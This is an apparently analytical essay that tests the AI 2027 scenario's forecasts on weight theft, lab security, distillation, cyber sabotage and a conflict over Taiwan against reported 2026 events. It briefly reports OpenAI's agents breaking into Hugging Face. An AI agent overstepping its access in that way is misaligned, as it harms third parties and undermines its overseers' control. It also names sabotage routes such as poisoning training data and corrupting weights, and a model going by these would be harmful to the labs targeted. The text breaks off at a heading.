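Dean's more specific numbers came from the January 2025 poll, which had only 10 participants. They gave a 47% chance that if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out within a month, and a 42% chance that a data centre on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028. With so few participants, one person moving from 10% to 90% would shift an average by eight points.

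Dean adjusted both figures upwards because the government pays more attention to AI in the scenario than it did when he asked the experts. He therefore assumes that Washington finds out within a month and that OpenBrain reaches SL5 around the end of 2027. The experts thought each of these slightly less likely than not, and RAND's five-year figure would put SL5 in about 2029. The choices are still defensible for a story, which has to pick one outcome.

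The two polls support the claim that theft is a serious danger this decade. They provide little evidence about whether it would happen in early 2027, and the claim that America would notice quickly is stronger than the poll supports.

### Why China steals only one model

Some readers think AI 2027 makes theft too hard. In an online discussion of the scenario, one called it naive to suppose that China could steal the weights only once or twice. China already has insiders at OpenBrain who know how its systems work, and it could also learn from the models' outputs through distillation.

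One of the scenario's writers replied that it was very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and that the team had found the choice a toss-up. The writer gave two reasons for stopping at Agent-2:

- OpenBrain and the American security agencies could quickly make another theft much harder and, above all, slower to prepare.
- China is only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to be worth the higher cost.

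The point about the size of the gap does not fit the rest of the scenario, in which a two-month lag in August 2027 matters far more than a six-month lag did in 2026. The Chinese leadership in the story seems to agree, since its doves want to try stealing the weights again that August.

The point about delay is much better. If China began copying OpenBrain's best model in August at the capped speed, it would finish in November at the earliest, but OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September. A slow theft is worth less when AI improves faster, so an egress limit protects a lab better during an AI research boom than in ordinary times. China also has few chances to try again, because OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes very good in December.

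A researcher who had commented on a draft of AI 2027 still guessed that China would steal again. He had become less confident in egress limits because companies were getting more of their models' ability from later stages of training and less from size, and because compression had improved. If a thief could fit the valuable part of a model into a much smaller file, a cap that delays a 10-terabyte theft by 100 days might delay the smaller theft by only a week or two.

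That seems the stronger position. In practice it depends on how far a lab can shrink its best model without making it much worse, which labs already want to do because smaller models are cheaper to run. The distillation argument is weaker against OpenBrain than against a real company, because outsiders cannot query a model that OpenBrain keeps in-house. If China did steal twice, the American lead would be even smaller than in AI 2027.

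### Kokotajlo's defence

In an interview for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Kokotajlo that some readers will find the theft too much like a spy film. He called the theft "quite plausible". He argued that China and the United States hack each other all the time, and that their spies will put more effort into it as AI becomes more important.

His main evidence was what security staff at the companies had told him. He said that they assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already got in and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it", and that they see their job as making theft difficult and annoying. He acknowledged that his team had not surveyed the companies' staff and had relied on the people it spoke to.

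Others had made the same claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, argued in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* that American companies were protecting their most important secrets no better than ordinary business software. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that private labs are too exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage, and describes every American frontier lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

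It is hard to know how much to rely on this agreement. People in this small field talk to one another, so their shared views are not independent evidence. Security staff also have reason to assume the worst, because doing so helps them find weaknesses and win budgets. "Penetrated" can mean anything from one compromised email account to a spy who can copy the weights.

Kokotajlo's argument about incentives does not depend on private conversations. The companies could divide researchers into teams that cannot see one another's work and give far fewer people access to the weights, but he says they mostly don't because it would slow them down and their rivals would overtake them. If he is right, the race between American companies makes the weights easier to steal.

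### Lab security in 2026

In 2024, RAND gave the companies a list of urgent measures, most of which they could carry out within about a year. The measures included keeping copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, running programmes to counter insider threats and hiring outside experts to simulate real attacks on the defences. None was fully in place across the industry at the time.

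The companies' promises since then have had modest aims. The standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025, roughly SL3, covered criminals and corporate spies but not states that specifically target the company. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that it was restricting internet access, isolating the environments in which it tests agents and "further controlling access to model weights". These steps would also help against spies, but OpenAI took them because of what its own agents had done.

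The best evidence of how secure this left the companies is a Financial Times report, published on 4 December 2026, on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, gives the main finding, which is that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3.

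Dean had forecast SL3 for that month a year and eight months earlier. If the reviews are right, he was close and perhaps slightly overestimated the companies' security. His forecast was not bold, because a company can reach SL3 by defending seriously against criminals and postponing defenses against states. But the theft scenario depends on this assumption more than any other, and it has held up. The rating rests on two unnamed people and covers only two companies, so Google's weights, which Dean thought were better protected, may be safer.

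In September, three hackers showed how little it can take to get inside one of these companies. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that they were security researchers in India from a small firm called Hacktron. They used Claude Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum and combined it with a weakness in OpenAI's sign-on system. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they reached internal systems in under 72 hours.

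Three people working for three days resemble RAND's second class of attacker, or at most the bottom of the third. A company at SL3 should have kept them out of anything important. But a well-run lab puts more barriers between its internal systems and its weights, so the breach is stronger evidence that OpenAI's general security was weak than that a similar team could have stolen a model.

It also suggests that RAND's classes of attacker need updating. In 2024 RAND defined them by money and staff, but an AI model can now do some of the staff's work. A lab that keeps the same defences will fall on RAND's security scale as small teams become able to do what once took large ones.

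That change has come a little faster than AI 2027 expected. Dean forecast that by December 2026 the best AI would solve all of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House committee in June that Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, had already done so. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of their attacks.

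The companies can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and for now their models are better than the public's. But the government help that Dean relies on to get OpenBrain to SL5 may be less useful than it sounds. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes American agencies' tests of the model on their own networks. Senator Mark Warner went further than the official, telling a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model had broken into almost all classified systems within hours.

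Finding a vulnerability does not always lead to a break-in, and a friendly tester may start with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain. Still, if the government's most carefully protected networks had many vulnerabilities in 2026, it seems optimistic to expect a company to become safe from the strongest states in the 12 months that Dean allows. The same model could also speed up repairs, as Dean argues, but there is no good public evidence yet on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

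### The known leaks and prosecutions

Frontier weights have leaked before, though no one has reported a state stealing them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies publish many of their models, so their security mattered less than a closed lab's would, but the leaks show that nobody can take a file back once it is out.

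Spies and thieves have had more publicly known success stealing labs' secrets than their model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported that OpenAI told its employees and board that April but did not disclose the breach publicly. The public learned of it from the press more than a year after it happened. The hacker is not believed to have reached the company's algorithms or training data.

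The best-known American prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. They said he began in 2022 and Google did not find out until late 2023. The files did not include model weights, but the case involved an insider with ordinary access and a slow response, the two things that make the AI 2027 theft believable.

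American companies complain more openly about distillation than about any other form of copying. Meserole warned the House committee that foreign rivals were using it on an industrial scale to transfer the abilities of American models without their safeguards. His written testimony does not mention a theft of weights, which is mild evidence that the companies he represents did not know of one in June 2026. But they would have had good reasons not to announce a theft at a public hearing, because it would be an embarrassing failure of their own security, whereas they can present distillation as abuse by customers.

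### What the lack of a known theft proves

The lack of public reports of a theft would be strong evidence that none has happened only if the public could expect to hear about one. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that some state had already stolen a frontier model's weights, and let d be the chance that the public would know by now if one had. Given the lack of reports, the probability of a theft should be p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

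If you started with a 20% probability that such a theft had happened and thought half of such thefts would become public, the lack of public reports should lower your estimate to 11%. If you thought only one in five would become public, your estimate should fall only to 17%. Under that second assumption, someone who started at 50%, as Kokotajlo's security contacts perhaps would, should still be at 44%.

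A low value of d seems more realistic. Dean's experts gave slightly less than even odds that the US government would notice within a month. Even if it noticed, it might say nothing, to protect its sources or to plan a response. The victim would want to keep its customers and investors calm, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about a much smaller breach in 2023. China would have no reason to boast. In AI 2027 itself, OpenBrain reports the theft to the White House, but the public might not have known for months.

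One reason to put d higher is that a state would presumably steal a model to use it, and a sudden jump in Chinese AI would make people suspicious. But an intelligence agency could keep a stolen model for its own hackers, and a company that learned from one could pass the gains off as the result of its own research.

The lack of reported weight thefts in 2026 is even weaker evidence against the scenario than against theft in general. In AI 2027, China's agencies believe they will get only one chance and leave Agent-1 alone, so a world on the scenario's path would also have no theft of weights to report by December 2026. The better evidence against the theft is that Beijing may lack a motive, since it has shown little sign that it thinks AGI is close. That offers limited protection, because stealing a model takes far less commitment than building a national project. Even RAND's most expensive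 class of operation, at $1 billion, would cost an eighth of what China put into its national AI fund.

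## What a stolen model would be worth

In AI 2027, stealing Agent-2 roughly triples the speed at which DeepCent improves its algorithms by August 2027. A theft in 2026 would have gained China much less, because American companies were selling access to most of their strongest models, and Chinese companies could use those models or learn from them without stealing the weights. Theft becomes much more attractive once a leading company stops selling its best model, as OpenBrain does in January 2027.

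Stolen weights are one of five main ways for AI capability to cross a border:

| Route | What the taker gets | How fast it goes stale | Risk of detection | Compute needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Months, or weeks if AI speeds up research | High, because terabytes leave a data centre | None for training, but a lot to run many copies |
| Algorithmic secrets | The recipe for a model | Slowly, until rivals learn it too | Low, because a conversation is enough | A full training run |
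| Distillation | Selected skills | When a better teacher model appears, but the taker can repeat it | Moderate, because the queries leave traces | Enough to train the student model |
| Published research and open weights | Whatever the developer releases | Rivals get it at the same time | None, because it is legal | The same as for anyone else |
| Hired staff | Know-how, including what failed | From the day they leave | Open and usually legal | Enough to test and use their ideas |

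### What Agent-2 does for DeepCent

In the scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. A thief gets the model without paying to train it, and its maker cannot cut off the thief's access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) adds that weights can reveal some of the methods used to develop them.

But a research workforce of AIs needs chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute in June 2027 on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 that write and test code, and 25% on experiments. DeepCent has about half as much compute, so it can run fewer copies and test fewer of their ideas. Mainly because of this, it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace in August.

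By the scenario's own numbers, the theft gains DeepCent about four months. If DeepCent were still six months behind in August, it would be where OpenBrain was in February, with a progress multiplier of about 3. Its actual multiplier is 10, which OpenBrain reached in June. This estimate is too low if the lag would have grown without the theft, and too high to the extent that secrets from China's spies contributed to the gain.

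The advantage from the theft fades quickly. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so a stolen copy is out of date by the next day. The theft brings DeepCent almost level in February, but six months later DeepCent is two months behind. In July OpenBrain's American competitors release models that approach Agent-2, and OpenBrain starts selling Agent-3-mini, which is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Anyone could then rent a model close to the one China stole, so the theft gives China about five months with a model it could not have got any other way.

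Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 would have been worth less. AI Futures Project estimates that the theft would have sped up Chinese research by nearly 50%. In the real world, Raschka's measure put the best Chinese model 93 days behind the leading public model in early December 2026, so stealing the leading model would have saved a Chinese company about three months. Stealing a better unreleased model would have saved more.

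### Why secrets become more valuable as research speeds up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Secrets that contain m months of ordinary research therefore cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2^(m/8). Six months of secrets have the same effect as 1.7 times as much compute, and a year's worth the same effect as nearly three times as much.

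If DeepCent stole all of OpenBrain's secrets, it could match OpenBrain's algorithms but would still have half the chips. Eight months of secrets would be worth a doubling of compute, but OpenBrain uses them too, so stealing them would not make up for DeepCent's shortage of chips. Anthropic's *2028* makes the related point that algorithms multiply compute and do not replace it, and that finding better ones also takes compute.

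When AI speeds up research, a month's secrets contain more progress. With a multiplier of 10, a month of OpenBrain's work in June 2027 equals ten ordinary months, which is equivalent to having 2.4 times the compute. With a multiplier of 25, a month's work in August is equivalent to almost nine times the compute. Diminishing returns would lower these figures, but the figures suggest that China's last spy at OpenBrain matters a great deal. Before the Americans catch him in August, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

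Secrets are also much harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain them, and the experts they consulted rated those that rely on people, such as careless conversations, as highly feasible even for amateurs. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get secrets, and that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could probably reproduce important ones from memory. A thief can take secrets without copying a file, so a company may never know it has lost them.

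AI Futures Project thinks such secrets will always leak to some extent, because stopping every leak would slow a company's research and drive people away. Dean expects that OpenBrain won't be able to protect its secrets from the strongest states until 2028, a few months after it can protect its weights, once it has cut access from 2,000 people to about 100.

Even if the secrets of how to train a model leak, stealing its weights would still help China, because a country short of chips would save the compute needed for a training run. Secrets are worth even less to a country with no serious AI project. In AI 2027, Russia regularly steals them but gets little use out of them.

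### Hired staff and published work

A rival can also learn secrets by hiring the people who know them. AI Futures Project describes companies luring away competitors' top researchers with higher salaries and then questioning them about their old employers' methods. A researcher who moves can tell a new employer which ideas failed, information that companies rarely publish. At the 2026 pace of progress, this knowledge would probably stay useful for months, but by August 2027 in the scenario, much of it would be out of date within weeks.

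*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, judged that China would almost certainly keep recruiting foreign talent and using economic espionage. American security measures could help it recruit. In the scenario's May 2027, for example, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-American staff to protect its secrets. Those who leave still know those secrets, and the scenario does not follow what they do next.

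Published work is free to everyone, but it gives no reader an advantage over another. In 2026 it probably helped American companies more than Chinese ones, because Chinese labs published more of their best models and methods. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades, gives an example in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The American company Cursor presented a coding model as its own, but it turned out to be a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

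### What distillation can copy

To distil a model, developers collect answers from a strong "teacher" model, discard the bad ones, and train a "student" model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which shows that distillation has become common. In an early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

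A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a Chinese team can ask an American model one expensive question, keep the answer, and train on it repeatedly. But distillation transfers selected skills rather than the whole model, and the student model still needs chips. Anthropic thinks distillation works poorly below some minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would also make it harder.

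American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens in total, whereas a frontier model learns from trillions. Answers from American models can therefore shape only the later stages of training, but those stages teach a model to reason and to carry out long tasks. A researcher who commented on a draft of AI 2027 thought its security forecast had ignored this. If later training becomes the main source of a model's abilities, distillation could capture much of the model's value without anyone stealing the weights.

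Distillation can also be fast. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks to use it.

### The accusations of 2026

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought were connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

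In February 2026, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer who uses Claude heavily might also reach. Individual fraudulent accounts are therefore hard to spot, which may be why the labs needed so many.

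The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly China-based groups of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that he thought the copies could not match the full abilities of the originals.

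In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They said the companies bought access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hide where a customer is, and switched suppliers when one blocked them.

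The agencies listed the models and skills that each company had copied, but some details don't fit. The list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for a later version of V3, but then the listed dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors are a reason not to rely on every item, though they don't clear the companies.

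The Reuters documents are better evidence that distillation is widespread, because the Chinese researchers described the work themselves, but they reveal less about how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

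Anthropic estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and cutting off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips. That would be much longer than the lead in 2026, but the estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two measures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against a large effect. It came out in late October, after eight months of public accusations, and on Raschka's measure it was closer to the American frontier than any earlier Chinese model. Either American companies had not managed to stop the copying, or Moonshot depended on it less than the agencies believed.

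### Graylin's reply and the argument about talent

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the day after the advisory. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry had claimed in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

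Graylin, who does not discuss AI 2027, makes a similar case. He says that most or all labs distil their own models and one another's. He argues that American companies are less likely to be caught because they can run open Chinese models on their own computers, where the developers cannot see what they do, while Chinese labs have to send their questions to American servers.

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Anthropic and the three agencies call distillation a legitimate technique, but they object to fake accounts, broken terms of service and the copying of restricted abilities. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as being over where theft ends and standard practice begins. Moonshot lets other companies adapt its open models, but Anthropic forbids training a competing model on Claude's answers without permission, so the fact that everyone distils does not settle the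 dispute.

Graylin also doubts that China's progress comes mostly from copying, since more than 40% of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. Those numbers show that Chinese labs have the people to do original work, but they don't rule out copying, since a good research team can make better use of distilled data than a weak one. Many of the researchers Graylin counts work in the United States. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that the United States still led in AI talent, because of immigration and its elite universities, but that its lead was shrinking. Tsinghua University alone had 643 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2021 to 2024.

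The AI 2027 team thinks talent matters less than compute, partly because OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If OpenAI divides its budget well and progress follows a simple power law in compute and talent, talent has an exponent of one seventh. Doubling talent would then speed up progress by 10%, and quadrupling it by 22%, much less than the 40% and 90% implied by the team's own model of AI research. Talent probably matters more than this calculation implies, since much of OpenAI's compute serves customers instead of research.

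Even the low figure matters in a close race, because a lab that works 10% faster gains about five weeks a year on its rival. Chinese talent therefore plausibly helped keep the gap small in 2026. It would matter much less in the scenario's 2027, when AIs do most of the research and, by June, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute.

### When cheaper routes stop being enough

Chinese companies could get much of the benefit of a stolen model in 2026 by renting an American one. According to the three agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and check its own software. Anthropic complains that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their research, which is what DeepCent wants Agent-2 for. Renting also has an advantage over theft, because the model runs on American chips instead of using up China's own.

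But a theft would have exposed China's spies, led American companies to tighten their security and invited retaliation, in return for a lead of a few months. As long as the best models are for sale, stealing the weights doesn't seem worth the risk for an AI company.

An intelligence agency might value a stolen model differently. In the spring of 2026, only selected organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so outsiders could not rent or distil it. Graylin argues that such an advantage is fleeting, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good at hacking and was on public sale. But Mythos Preview did clearly better in CAISI's test of turning software flaws into attacks. An outside agency that wanted the best hacking model could get it only by stealing it.

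OpenBrain creates the same situation for all AI research when it keeps Agent-2 in-house. DeepCent can still get secrets from spies, but it would need time and chips to turn them into a model. Each month of delay also puts it further behind than before, because OpenBrain's research is speeding up. By early 2027, stealing the model could be the only way for DeepCent to stay close, though the theft would have been hard to justify in 2026.

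American policy could make that point come sooner. The three agencies want companies to block suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they receive. If this works, Chinese labs will lose their cheapest source of American capability and have more reason to steal weights. Reviewers thought OpenAI and Anthropic could not protect their weights from a determined state. Chip controls make a theft less valuable, because China would have fewer chips to run the stolen model on.

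## Cyber retaliation, Taiwan and strikes on data centres

In AI 2027, the United States and China move towards war after China steals Agent-2. The escalation begins with cyberattacks and troop movements around Taiwan. Later, Chinese hawks call for action against the island and the Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Neither of the scenario's endings includes an invasion or a bombing.

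The cyberattacks are the most believable of these steps, but the AI 2027 team itself forecasts that they will achieve little until late 2027. Attacking Taiwan would be a slow and very expensive way for China to catch up in a race that lasts only months. Leaders would have to be much surer of what AI was about to do than any government has seemed so far before they would bomb a data centre.

### How much sabotage slows each side

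The first American cyberattacks do little damage, but later ones do more. Dean measures the damage by how much the attacks reduce a rival's progress multiplier. In December 2027, American attacks slow DeepCent by 40%, so its multiplier is 200 instead of about 333. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by 5%, so its multiplier is 1,000 instead of about 1,053.

Dean ties these figures to each side's "hacking horizon". A model has a horizon of five hours if it can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals five hours.

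| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
| American attacks slow DeepCent by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

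The attackers work in secret at first, because a hidden bug can delay a rival's research for weeks or months. As relations get worse, both sides care less about being caught. The defenders also have AI agents, which keep finding and fixing bugs. OpenBrain starts with weaker defences because its data centres are spread across the United States, but DeepCent's models are too far behind at hacking to take much advantage of this.

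OpenBrain stays ahead mainly for reasons other than sabotage. In December 2027 its multiplier is five times DeepCent's, and it would still be about three times as high if neither side had attacked the other. The threat of attack also harms China in a way that the percentages may not include. In the scenario's August 2027, the only Chinese chips outside the national project are at sites where security is too weak for DeepCent to risk using them.

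One of Dean's footnotes contradicts his table. It explains the measure with an example in which China slows OpenBrain by 10% in August 2027, but the table gives 3%. The 10% figure is for American attacks on DeepCent.

### The poll behind the forecast

The main evidence for the 40% is one question in the January 2025 poll of ten people at a security workshop. It asked them to suppose that China's best AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and to estimate how long the American horizon would have to be for sabotage to gain the United States an extra month's lead within three months. The result was 23 days. Gaining one month in three means slowing the other side by about a third. Dean takes the answers to mean that this would need a 10- to 50-fold advantage, and he forecasts that OpenBrain will have a 50-fold advantage by December 2027.

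This is weak support for a precise figure. If the 23 is an average, one extreme answer could have produced it. For example, nine people answering 10 days and one answering 142 would average about 23. The question also covered only a large American advantage, so the 10% for August 2027 and all the figures for Chinese attacks are Dean's own judgement.

Dean is also unsure how long attackers will keep the edge. He "tentatively" expects both sides to approach a limit in 2028 at which defence has the advantage. Sabotage would then be most useful in the period after AI becomes very good at finding flaws but before defenders have used it to remove most of them.

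### What AI could do in hacking in 2026

Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten that hacking would be one of the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics, ahead of bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially fast at coding and a hacker needs no laboratory. He expected governments to come under heavy pressure to step in. His forecast has held up well, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview showed.

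AI has become good at hacking slightly faster than Dean forecast, because Mythos Preview solved all the Cybench hacking problems months before December 2026, the date he forecast. He also expected the best American model that month to do the work of three top hackers on day-long tasks.

The American lead in hacking also looked at least as large as Dean expected. He has DeepCent solving 90% of Cybench when OpenBrain solves 100%. The American and British governments found a wider gap when they tested Kimi K3 in July, especially at turning known flaws into working attacks.

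None of these tests involved sabotaging an AI project. A saboteur has to find the right computers and get into a network that may have no outside connections. The damage has to look like an ordinary fault, or engineers will find the cause and repair it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, thinks people exaggerate how easy such attacks are. He told ChinaTalk that Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, was "really hard to achieve". He also expects very good security at any data centre that governments consider decisive.

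On the other hand, sabotage of a training run can be hard to detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that training results are hard to predict even without sabotage, so a company whose new model disappoints may not suspect an attack. The paper lists several ways to cause disappointing results, including poisoning training data, corrupting weights and interfering with the software that handles faulty chips.

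Horowitz is right about getting in, and Hendrycks and colleagues are right about staying hidden, so insiders matter a great deal because they could do much of the damage without hacking through an air gap. In AI 2027, neither side has any insiders left by the end of August 2027. Dean has China catching the last American spy in May and the Americans catching the last Chinese spy in August. The 40% slowdown in December would therefore have to come almost entirely from hacking a site designed to withstand hacking.

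### Why a losing China might attack Taiwan

Taiwan first comes up in AI Futures Project's scenario in mid-2026, months before the theft, when some Party members discuss blockading or fully invading the island to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. So far, only the scenario's date for that discussion has passed, and nobody outside the leadership could confirm whether it took place.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI could lead to such an attack, though it does not mention AI 2027. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. For years many people thought this protected the island, since a war would cut off chips that China needed too. American export controls have weakened that protection by denying China the best chips, which the United States depends on for its lead in AI. If Beijing thought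 the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, taking the island could both achieve unification and cut off America's supply of advanced chips.

Robert Wright makes a similar argument in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*. He thinks American officials have failed to see that their chip controls make a war more likely. He writes that if the United States looked close to AGI, disabling TSMC's factories could become a goal in itself for China.

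The argument also gives China a reason to hurry. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can do without Taiwan before 2030. Once it can, an attack would do less damage to American AI. They note that Xi has ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027, that the next Party congress is due late that year, and that the United States and Taiwan elect presidents in 2028.

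Slowing American AI progress is a good reason for China to attack only if its leaders believe that AI will decide the contest between the two countries. A war must also slow AI progress more in the United States than in China, and China must be able to use the time it gains.

### Whether Beijing believes enough to attack

China's leaders gave little public sign in 2026 of thinking that AGI was close. Their government is also unlikely to start a war over chips, since it won't let in American chips that it could buy.

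According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China will probably follow American AI closely, and American companies' security is too weak to prevent this. But influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have excellent intelligence about an American project and still not find it frightening.

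However, Chinese leaders would have good reason to change their beliefs by the time the hawks speak up in AI 2027. By then, OpenBrain has announced AGI, anyone can buy Agent-3-mini, and DeepCent is running the stolen Agent-2. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think progress in American labs, chip controls and alarming American rhetoric could all lead Beijing to reassess. The premise is weak as a description of China in 2026 but reasonable for the scenario's August 2027.

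### Who would lose more from a war over chips

A war would badly damage American AI companies, which depend on TSMC, but on the scenario's timetable the damage would come too slowly to help China.

In August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier of 25 speeds up only the algorithmic half of its progress, so total progress is about 13 times as fast as normal. If new chips stopped arriving, it would still be 12.5 times as fast, a loss of only 4%. With the multiplier of 2 that Dean forecasts for December 2026, the same loss of chips would slow total progress by a third. An attack on Taiwan would therefore slow American AI progress most when, in the scenario, China's leaders have the least reason to fear that progress.

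Chips already in American data centres would keep working, but the loss would grow with time because OpenBrain needs chips to test its ideas. At the growth rate Dean expects, OpenBrain would have about a third less compute than planned after four months without deliveries. In the race ending, however, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of those four months.

In a war over Taiwan, China would probably lose access to chips faster than the United States. It could lose the chips it rents abroad within days. The supply of smuggled chips would also dry up, because TSMC makes most of them too. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, also argues that China depends on Taiwan. Its author is unsure which country would come out ahead, because much depends on how quickly each could make chips at home.

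China's factories could not fill the gap quickly. Based on figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, Huawei would need about 16 years at its 2026 pace to make as much computing power as American companies already own. It would also lose access to the foreign memory chips it has relied on.

Capturing TSMC's factories would probably not help either. The forum post predicts that one side would destroy them. Much of TSMC's strength is its engineers' know-how, and China would struggle to win their cooperation after an invasion. A blockade might suit Beijing better. China could threaten the supply of chips and offer to restore it in return for looser export controls, which would give China chips rather than only deny them to others.

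The argument is stronger if AI develops more slowly than in the scenario. Most of the compute in use is only a year or two old, so an attack five years before superintelligence would deprive the Americans of most of the chips they were going to use to build it. The forum post cites two estimates of how long the damage would last. In one, other companies take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world production of processors falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A reader replied that the second estimate dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona factory opened.

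China would also lose more than chips by attacking Taiwan. In *If China Attacks Taiwan*, Logan Wright, Charlie Vest and colleagues (2025) describe connected damage to its economy, army, social stability and foreign relations. China would have to accept all of this to gain a few months in AI, when it already believed that a few months might not be enough.

### Why a war might start for other reasons

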